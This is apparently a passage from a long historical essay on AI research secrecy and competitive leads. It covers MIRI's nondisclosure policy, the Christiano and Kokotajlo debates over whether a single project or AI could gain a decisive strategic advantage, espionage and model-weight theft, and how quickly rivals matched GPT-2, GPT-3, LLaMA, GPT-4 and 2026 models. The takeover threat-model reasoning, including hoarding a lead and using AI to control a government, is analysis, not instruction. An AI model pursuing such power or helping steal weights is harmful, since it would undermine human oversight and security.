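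This is close to Yudkowsky's adequate level, at which people learn only what they need to know. It may also have hindered the free conversation that privacy was meant to allow. Taylor wrote that people also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because serious discussion of the subject might make AI arrive sooner. She found it hard to object to the restrictions because they limited what she could say about them.

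Taylor described having a severe mental health crisis in 2017 and thought this environment had contributed to it, but Scott Alexander blamed the influence of somebody outside MIRI. Her follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards*, is partly a reply to him. Soares believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations.

People also remember the rule's origin differently. Taylor remembered hearing it announced at a meeting and objecting, and thought MIRI might then have changed it. In another account, researchers who wanted closed projects kept debating how much should be private, including who was working on what, until an executive told them to bring any difficulties to him so they could get back to research.

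Readers discussing the announcement went further into security than MIRI had. One thought that hiding work from colleagues was self-defeating, since people who understood the danger of AI ought to be as productive as possible, and needing permission to talk would prevent that. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies limit what trusted people know because even they sometimes make mistakes, and no organisation can reduce that risk to zero. A third suggested that MIRI needed rules before it had a dangerous secret, because it might be too late to introduce them once it knew it had one.

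Another reader said that if a powerful intelligence agency came to believe MIRI was a year or two from building artificial general intelligence, the agency would hack or spy on MIRI to get everything it had. The reader thought that any plan to build such an AI independently would need great secrecy, but doubted that MIRI could outpace DeepMind, especially if its researchers could not talk to one another. Rules that keep colleagues from asking each other questions would do little against a hacker who could read all their files.

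### From private research to public argument

MIRI had closed its research partly because it thought others were better placed to do outreach. One participant in the 2021 discussion answered the charge that MIRI was a campaigning group by saying it had been almost silent for four years. By 2024 MIRI had reversed its priorities, putting communications and policy ahead of technical alignment research. It hired new staff for this work and became active in Washington.

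In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), which continued into January 2026, a defender of MIRI's plans cited its recent book and the publicity around it as evidence that MIRI could succeed at something it had never tried before. MIRI's next projects would again be unlike its earlier work, so donors would find them hard to assess from its record.

In this later period, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed, on MIRI's behalf, an international treaty. In 2018 MIRI had hoped to prevent harm by controlling what its own researchers released. Under the treaty, governments would instead restrict dangerous work at every laboratory, including those that had never seen MIRI's ideas.

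## 2018 to 2021: Can a lead survive a slow takeoff?

In February 2018, nine months before MIRI closed its research, Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, which argued that AI would probably take years to transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now. Christiano argued that worse versions of a technology are easier to build, so slightly worse AI will come before extremely powerful AI. Because the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, it would change the world beyond recognition before the most powerful systems arrived. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano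 On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky answered that a system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability. He again cited chimpanzees, which have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but not 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the environment. The disagreement also affects how much a partial leak helps a follower. A follower that steals most of the leader's insights gets most of the benefit immediately if Christiano is right, but may get very little until it has the last insight if Yudkowsky is right.

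A slow takeoff also gives followers time to use what they learn. If a follower needs nine months to obtain an advance and put it to work, it could do this five times during a four-year takeoff but would not finish once during a two-week one. Bostrom had already thought it plausible that several projects would go through a slow takeoff at the same time. By 2019 many people had concluded that no project could get a decisive strategic advantage in a slow takeoff, because trade and theft would keep the others only slightly behind.

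### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had an advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier equivalent to at least 400 chess rating points, which gives a player about a 90 per cent chance of winning. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. He also imagined Germany in 1939 travelling back to fight the world of 1910. One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry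 of 1910 could not have supplied enough.

If a 30-year lead was once decisive, then a lead of three years should be decisive when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster. A lead of a given length is therefore worth more as progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo then used a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each innovation it makes, and can use all public innovations plus its own hoard. In an invented example, 1,000 innovations are public, the leader hoards 100, and nine followers each hoard 80 different ones. The followers have 720 private innovations between them, but each can use only 1,080 in total, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more innovations discover new ones faster, the gap grows.

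This works only if the hoard stays private. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common while research sped up enormously, because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. He was not particularly confident about this, because AI might make spying either easier or harder. He noted that England had passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs had smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. Still, he thought an AI project would be much less leaky than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for a far shorter time.

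A project that hoards its innovations also gives up the money it could make by selling them. Kokotajlo thought investors, parent companies or governments would fund it instead. He noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

In the scenario Kokotajlo considered reasonably likely, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, still using public research but keeping their own results to themselves. The leader begins a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months. Kokotajlo wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, the remaining lead is decisive only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

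### Can a project afford not to sell?

Christiano replied in the comments that companies let others use their technology because the income pays for developing more, so a project that refuses to sell will fall behind competitors that do. He added that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could dominate the world by selling products, without hoarding the technology. Kokotajlo doubted that selling would be enough, because such a company would eventually attract so much attention that governments would tax or nationalise it, or rivals would copy it.

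Rapid growth makes hoarding harder to finance. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that if AI research were speeding up the economy this much, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into it. Even Google could not afford to keep up without making some short-term profit. If a hoarding project's backers provided $10 billion a year, while a rival started with the same budget and doubled it every year from its sales, the rival would be spending $80 billion after three years. Kokotajlo accepted that backers who could afford the leading project one year might be poor compared with those funding AI research the next. He suggested that a government could get round this by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

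Dai proposed the less drastic solution of selling access to an AI without handing over the software, as Google does with its search engine. This would bring in income while keeping the code and methods private, though customers could still learn something from how the AI behaved.

Followers might also pool their research and deny it to the leader. Kokotajlo answered that a large coalition would have many members who might leak or sell its secrets, so spying would be easier for the leader than for the coalition. To keep its secrets, the coalition would have to concentrate power in a few hands, which would make it much like a single project. Another participant doubted that protection from spies was usually worth giving up trade.

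The 30-year figure also came from comparing countries. One reader pointed out that a project spending $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that the conquistador Hernán Cortés had landed with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. The example shows that income is a poor measure of the power to conquer, but it doesn't show that an AI company would have the advantages Cortés had. Christiano did agree that a major power might pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

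### Ideas ahead and months ahead

None of these objections identified what Kokotajlo came to regard as his big mistake. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.) The two are related as follows:

lead in years = ideas the follower lacks / ideas the follower gains per year

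Suppose the leader has kept secret 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and the lead shrinks to less than four months, even without leaks.

At the old pace, a decisive lead of 30 years would be 3,000 ideas. The leader had a tenth of that before the speed-up and still has a tenth afterwards, so faster progress has not brought it closer to a decisive advantage. To keep its lead at three years, it would have to increase its hoard tenfold. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leader was producing a large share of the progress.

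He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally and providing most of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

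A lead can therefore survive a slow takeoff if the leader's private research causes much of the acceleration. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get a decisive advantage. A leader might also extend its lead by attracting the best staff or lobbying for rules that hold back competitors. He still believed that leads of four months to three years were reasonably common in technology, and that such a lead would probably be decisive if a project could maintain it. But he no longer thought a project was likely to maintain its lead just by hoarding. He recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the year's best posts.

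He also suggested that a company might use its advantage to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made more effective. This might require a smaller lead than defeating the United States in a war, which he was not imagining, but the post's military comparisons don't help to estimate how much smaller.

### What spies could take, and what stopping them would cost

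Spying was one factor in Kokotajlo's argument and the main subject of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021). The paper argued that spies would matter most if AI advanced through a few abstract insights, which are easy to pass on. They would matter less if developers could reach powerful AI by scaling up existing kinds of neural network, because a follower would still need the computing power. Even then, spies could steal engineering details and methods of preparing data.

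Research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on, would be much harder to steal. Researchers usually learn it by working with someone who has it. If the leading project is ahead mainly because of its researchers' taste, a follower may gain more by hiring some of those researchers than by copying the project's files.

The essay also suggests that people might spy on AI companies out of patriotism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to everyone. Money might be a stronger motive than it was for atomic spies, because they could expect decades in prison or execution if caught, whereas a company's employee might lose a job or face a lawsuit.

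The essay argues that espionage shortens the leader's lead and makes rivals more hostile, and it cites the atomic spies as evidence. They may have saved the Soviet Union two or three years on the bomb, and the discovery of one spy in 1946 may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. The author knew of a model by Stafford and others in which a narrower gap can make a race between bitter enemies safer, but thought the added hostility would outweigh this benefit.

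The reader who questioned whether spying adds much hostility thought most of it would come from each side wanting to own the result, or believing that an AI loyal to its rival was worse than one with random goals. Companies get angry about industrial espionage, the reader wrote, but it was not clear that this changed how hard they competed. The essay's author replied that spying does seem to have increased enmity historically. Both could be right, since discovering a spy might badly damage relations between moderate rivals but make little difference between bitter ones. But the bitter rivals are the ones that a narrower gap might make safer. If their hostility is already close to its maximum, spying can add little to offset that benefit, and whether it is harmful depends mainly on which race model is correct.

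The same reader argued that without secrecy there would be no espionage, though somebody might have to force the projects to open up. The author answered that espionage does harm mainly by shrinking the leader's lead, and giving everything away would shrink it even more. Openness might reduce enmity, but this would justify the loss only if enmity mattered far more than anything else. The 2013 race model with public information supports the author, since openness that removed 90 per cent of the lead would have to reduce enmity by more than 90 per cent to make the race safer. If the lead came mostly from unequal computing power, openness would shrink it much less and so would be easier to justify.

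But the essay recommends secrecy only with reservations. If outsiders cannot examine an AI system, they are less likely to notice that its goals differ from what its developers intended. Secrecy rules also tend to spread and outlast the reasons for them, which could keep safety warnings from reaching other developers.

Heavy countermeasures might also drive away the people a careful project most needs. If the project rejects researchers after strict background checks, a less careful competitor can hire them. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Screening staff too strictly may give rivals more knowledge than a spy would have taken, including the tacit knowledge that is hardest to steal.

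### Worked example: a six-month leak at two speeds of progress

Kokotajlo's argument depends most on the premise that leaks are slow compared with progress. Even a project with excellent researchers and unlimited money gains no lasting advantage from private research if rivals use the results almost as soon as it does.

The formula used earlier to compare Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views, 2^(D/T), shows how much this matters. (T is the leader's doubling time and D is the follower's delay.) Suppose that everything leaks and that the follower is using it six months later, but makes no progress of its own. If the leader's ability doubles every two years, it is

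2^(6/24) ≈ 1.19 times as able as the follower.

If its ability doubles every three months, it is

2^(6/3) = 4 times as able.

So the same leak leaves the leader with an advantage of 19 per cent in the first case and 300 per cent in the second. But leaks might speed up too.

| Leader's ability doubles every | Leaked work is in use after | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
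| 2 years | 6 months | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 times |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 23 days | 1.19 times |

In the last row, the delay shrinks by the same factor as the doubling time, so the leader gains nothing from faster progress. Even a fourfold advantage may not be decisive. Progress in the second row is eight times faster than in the first, so a six-month lead equals four years of progress at the old pace, far less than Kokotajlo's 30.

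### Do leaks speed up with everything else?

Some parts of spying seem likely to stay slow however fast the research goes. An agent, for example, takes years to rise through a rival organisation. But a spy who is already in place can copy a great deal at once. If a follower copies everything once a year and can use it immediately, it is on average six months behind. If progress doubles every three months, the leader's advantage grows to a factor of 16 just before each theft and then disappears. How often thefts succeed therefore matters less if the follower can make good use of the moment when it has caught up.

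Followers also need time to understand what they have taken. In the 2019 discussion, one reader thought 30 years had been plenty of time to learn to use stolen industrial knowledge, but that four months might be too short to learn to use a leading team's source code as skilfully as the team itself. Another expected this learning to speed up along with the rest of research, partly because machines could do more of the testing.

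The same disagreement returned in August 2025, when Forethought published *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, on whether the country leading in AI could get a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. In the discussion of the piece, Kokotajlo repeated that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. He argued that if one country were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals would copy its products too late for it to matter. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, given that copiers start with extra clues.

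Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI. He agreed that if other countries had equally good AI, technology might spread almost 100 times faster too. If their AI was six months behind, he expected them to copy faster than unaided humans but much more slowly than the leader invented. Davidson accepted that such copying could be too slow in a very rapid intelligence explosion, where a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

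They also agreed that spying would become harder once AIs had replaced the people who knew a project's secrets, because there would be nobody left to recruit. Davidson thought spying and hacking accounted for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that selling and publishing probably mattered more.

Neither of them discussed what Kokotajlo's concession implies for theft. A follower normally copies slowly because its AI is worse than the leader's. But if it steals the leader's weights and has enough chips to run them, it immediately has equally good AI, which it can use to make sense of everything else it has stolen. The premise that leaks are slow is therefore much more plausible for ideas and know-how than for a finished model.

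## 2019 to 2023: How quickly rivals matched GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Most of the arguments so far rest on the history of bombs and steamships, or on thought experiments, because there was no AI race to measure when they were made. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which moved it ahead of other developers of language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Each time, outsiders could see roughly how long rivals took to catch up and what they needed to do so.

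### GPT-2: a model that students could copy

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published only a paper and a much smaller version. Citing its Charter, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

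OpenAI then adopted what it called a staged release. The February version was 8 per cent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the next, in May, was about a quarter. A half-sized version followed in August. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model with its code and weights on 5 November.

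By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed a similar model called Grover in May, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had since trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large. None of these groups had released a full-sized model, and some had deliberately copied OpenAI's staged release. Capable rivals were therefore only months behind, and the public had to wait for a full-sized model partly because those rivals also withheld theirs.

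In 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to copy the full GPT-2 model with about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 (*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, 2019). Google lent Leahy hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's for free. But the copy was much worse than the original, as Leahy acknowledged in an *Addendum* (2019). On one standard test its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy blamed differences in the training set-up, some of which OpenAI had not described, and decided not to release the model.

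Two master's students at Brown University did better, although they had never worked on language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model's predictions were about as good as GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They published their weights before OpenAI did. Google again donated the computing power, which they valued at about $50,000. They rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and adapted Grover's code, whose settings they hardly had to change.

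Leahy had the hardware and OpenAI's paper, but not the details the paper left out. The Brown students got a working substitute for them from another laboratory. Withholding the code therefore protected OpenAI only until somebody else published something similar. Gokaslan later said that with the training code NVIDIA released that September, and enough money, a high school student could train such a model. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and noted that determined people could replicate language models without its help.

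### GPT-3: who caught up, and when

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020, was harder to copy than GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters and took roughly a hundred times as much computing power to train. The paper explained the method, but OpenAI did not release the weights and let customers use the model only through its own servers.

The most thorough account of what followed is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier. Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly. He also interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it had a similar basic design and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Many of his figures are best guesses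 that could be several times too high or too low.

The table lists the main models he found, with his estimates of when their developers had them working.

| Model | Developer | Ready by about | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | Plausibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | June 2021 | Similar |
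| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | July 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-sponsored laboratory | September 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar at first sight, later judged worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | Similar at first sight, later judged worse |
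| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (China) | August 2022 | Probably better |

Size alone is weak evidence of whether a follower has caught up. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* listed several of these models and warned that larger ones were not necessarily better. PanGu-α, a Chinese model from Huawei and its partners, had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that PanGu-α was clearly less capable than GPT-3.

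His best-known figure is that a rival had a better model within seven months, counting from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. But he guessed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, which would put the gap between the ends of the two training runs at about 14 months. DeepMind then waited a year to publish Gopher, so anyone relying on published papers would have put the gap at 19 months. A project deciding whether it has time for six months of safety work needs the 14-month figure, which neither company could have calculated at the time without inside information about the other.

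Cottier originally counted Meta's OPT-175B, published about 23 months after GPT-3, as the first successful explicit attempt to replicate it. Researchers who met Meta's conditions could download the weights. Readers objected that the model was much less useful than GPT-3 in practice, regardless of its test scores, and Cottier agreed, saying he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. The lag for freely shared models was therefore longer than 23 months.

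### What held followers back

Computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's whole project, including experiments and failed runs, used about $49 million worth, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. He estimated $6 million for Meta's copy, mainly because newer chips did up to six times as much work for about the same rental price. In a typical project of this kind, computing power cost about 16 times as much as salaries, and collecting the raw text cost less than either.

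Engineering skill came next. Few people had mastered training a model across hundreds of chips, and Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Money could make up for some missing experience. He thought that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by 2022, because they would have had to get nearly everything right first time. With $10 million, four moderately experienced people might have managed it.

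EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded, set out to replicate GPT-3 and ran into this barrier. The cloud company CoreWeave let it use chips for free, but not enough of them, and in February 2022 the group released a much smaller and weaker model. The model's lead contributor thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only chips. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a well-funded company that did its own AI research, or from a partnership with one.

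The largest laboratories already had the chips and the engineers. In Cottier's view, Google and DeepMind were not convinced until GPT-3 that making language models bigger would pay off so reliably. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work by six months, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was possible. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had already begun scaling up its models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

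OpenAI had tried to avoid attention by making the paper dull and publishing no blog post with it. Public interest stayed low for about six weeks, until early customers began posting examples of what the model could do, including writing working code. A company selling a product can keep its methods secret much more easily than it can hide that the product works. Cottier ranked publicity as the most important influence that sped followers up, ahead of donated computing power and open software tools.

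### Publication, open tools and theft

The developers in all nine case studies published their model's design and main training settings. Cottier estimated that a complete list of settings saves a follower about 8 per cent of the computing cost of a GPT-3-like model. EleutherAI adopted OpenAI's settings instead of searching for its own, which may have saved it a month. The lack of public training code probably delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by two weeks.

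Each of these savings is small, but they add up. Cottier called the process a diffusion cascade. One group releases software, another a dataset, and a third a paper on how to divide the work among thousands of chips, until a follower can fill most of the gaps even though nobody has published the leading model. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used NVIDIA's open training software. Hanson argued in 2008 that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a wide community, and this part of GPT-3's history fits his argument well.

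Staff moves are harder to trace. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Several of GPT-3's creators left to found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021, and one reader of the study guessed that they had privately matched GPT-3 within about six months. Cottier's survey covered only models that developers had made public, so it would have missed such a model.

Cottier found no case of anyone stealing or leaking a GPT-3-like model. Two security specialists at Anthropic could not think of a real theft of any machine-learning model either, although one pointed out that a victim might keep quiet about it. This evidence is limited, because Cottier left leaks and espionage outside the study's scope and a successful thief leaves little for a researcher to find. Still, publication, money and chips seem sufficient to explain when each follower produced its model. Information about capabilities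 apparently did spread informally, and at least two people at leading laboratories agreed with Cottier that news of unpublished work sometimes reached their peers elsewhere.

Secrecy would have given OpenAI some extra time, but perhaps not much. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on how performance improves with scale, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. In the formula used for MIRI's research, R was about half a year, so keeping the idea secret any longer would have gained nothing.

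Cottier expected that the leading laboratories would publish less and that the incentive to steal from them would grow. The next two cases came within months of the study.

### LLaMA: the weights get out

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The company published the method and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

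This was a leak rather than espionage, and given how many people had access it is not surprising. To take invented numbers, if 1,000 people have the files and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on in a given week, the chance of a leak within the first week is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

Meta had shared OPT-175B on similar terms, and Cottier knew of no leak. LLaMA was a more tempting target because its smaller versions could run on equipment that hobbyists owned. In Meta's tests, even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. This was partly due to DeepMind's finding, published in March 2022, that developers got better results for the same computing power by training smaller models on more text. Cottier had calculated that this cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. The leak was therefore probably the first time that anyone could download a model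 better than GPT-3, nearly three years after OpenAI had announced it.

Outsiders quickly built on LLaMA. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran it on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that followed instructions. They had trained it for less than $600 on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models, an early case of distillation. At the end of the month a Berkeley-led group released Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had shared online. Academics with approved access could have done some of this without the leak, but the leak let everybody else use and extend the results.

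In early May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat here is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo argued that outsiders needed only weeks and hundreds of dollars to solve problems Google was still struggling with. It also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were nearly as good, and that Google could hardly keep its methods secret while its researchers regularly left for other companies. It recommended that Google learn from the outsiders and publish more.

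The memo was right that people could adapt a model cheaply, but it said much less about the cost of building one. Most of the projects it cited started from weights that Meta had spent millions of dollars to produce. The memo also relied on generous comparisons. Vicuna's developers had asked GPT-4 to judge the answers, and reported that their model reached about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Later in May, other Berkeley researchers found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its confident style well enough to impress human judges, but closed little of the gap in factual knowledge or problem-solving.

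The leak gave no rival a way past OpenAI, because LLaMA was not the leading model, but it showed how little time a follower needs once it has the weights. Cottier had estimated that running BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, would cost about $240 a day. The leak mattered less after July, when Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor to nearly everyone, including most businesses.

### GPT-4: matched without a recipe

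OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its technical report gave test results but not the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding these details. It had predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less. In the summer of 2023, SemiAnalysis published what it said were the main details of GPT-4's design, but OpenAI did not confirm them.

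Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, reporting scores slightly above GPT-4's on most tests, and released the model two months later. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024, also beat the original GPT-4's published scores. Later that month it briefly overtook OpenAI's newest version in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 appeared, Meta released the weights of a model that roughly matched it.

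OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its internal lead was longer than the release dates suggest. It also kept improving GPT-4 while its rivals caught up, so they had matched a version that OpenAI had largely superseded.

Measured from one public announcement to the next, the gaps were as follows.

| Leading model | Comparable models from rivals | Gap | What the rivals had to go on |
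|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Grover, May 2019; OpenGPT-2, before November 2019 | 3 to 9 months | A published method; for OpenGPT-2, also Grover's code |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | HyperCLOVA, May 2021; Gopher, December 2021 | 12 to 19 months | A published method, but no weights |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023; Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9 to 12 months | The product, earlier research and experienced staff |

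Rivals matched GPT-4 at least as quickly as they had matched GPT-3, even though OpenAI had told them far less about it. Secrecy may still have slowed them, because other changes had made catching up easier. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had brought a lot of money into the field, rivals no longer needed convincing that larger models worked, and some of GPT-3's creators were now running Anthropic. But secrecy alone did not preserve a lead of more than about a year.

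### The early assumptions after 2023

Bostrom expected leads of a few months to a few years, and all of these leads fall within that range. They are shorter than the 26-month average in his table of Cold War technologies, where spies often helped the follower. No known theft was involved here, which suggests that leads can be short even without spying. The short leads also support Hanson's expectation that developers would mostly learn from one another more than Yudkowsky's expectation that improvements would stay with the project that made them.

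Writers who expected ideas to spread mainly by lawful means were also right about this period. Most of what followers used came through the channels Bostrom listed in 2017, which were publications, code and staff changing jobs. The exception is LLaMA, which leaked after Meta had already chosen to share its weights widely.

Early writers were less accurate about computing power. In 2014 Bostrom assumed that researchers needed only a personal computer, and Alexander later admitted that he had imagined algorithms that could simply leak. By 2020, a follower could read almost everything about GPT-3 and still lack the computing power to build it. Bostrom came closer in his paper on openness, where he predicted that if algorithms were shared, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. But computing power protects a particular model only for a while, so a laboratory that relies on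 it has to keep spending more to stay ahead.

These years provide little evidence about whether a laboratory can keep its weights from a determined government, because although GPT-3 and GPT-4 were valuable products, no state had good reason to think that having either would decide a war. The period also doesn't settle whether a lead makes developers more careful. OpenAI's lead was long enough for it to spend about six months making GPT-4 safer before release. It had also delayed the GPT-3 paper by several months, but a senior employee remembered the wait as nerve-racking because another laboratory might have published first.

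The largest gap in the evidence is that it all comes from before any intelligence explosion. People did nearly all the research behind these models, with little help from the models themselves. A laboratory that was a year ahead therefore had a better product, but its researchers did not work many times faster than its rivals'. Kokotajlo and Christiano had disagreed about how much a lead is worth once AI speeds up research, and Yudkowsky had expected a small group of final insights to make an enormous difference. Rivals matched GPT-4 within a year, but that is consistent with any of their views, because AI had not yet begun to drive its own progress.

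## 2024 to 2026: Closed laboratories, copied models and the lead today

After GPT-4, the leading American laboratories mostly stopped explaining how they built their best models, but rivals kept catching up. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on who measured the gap and which tests they used.

### How far behind the open models are

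Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models in the world from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it measured the lag by finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

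The test makes it easy for an open model to count as having caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

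Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates these figures. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, slightly less than the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

Other estimates use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how much earlier a closed model first reached each open model's score. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's comparison of hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for hacking and for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them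 private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, one Chinese model (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
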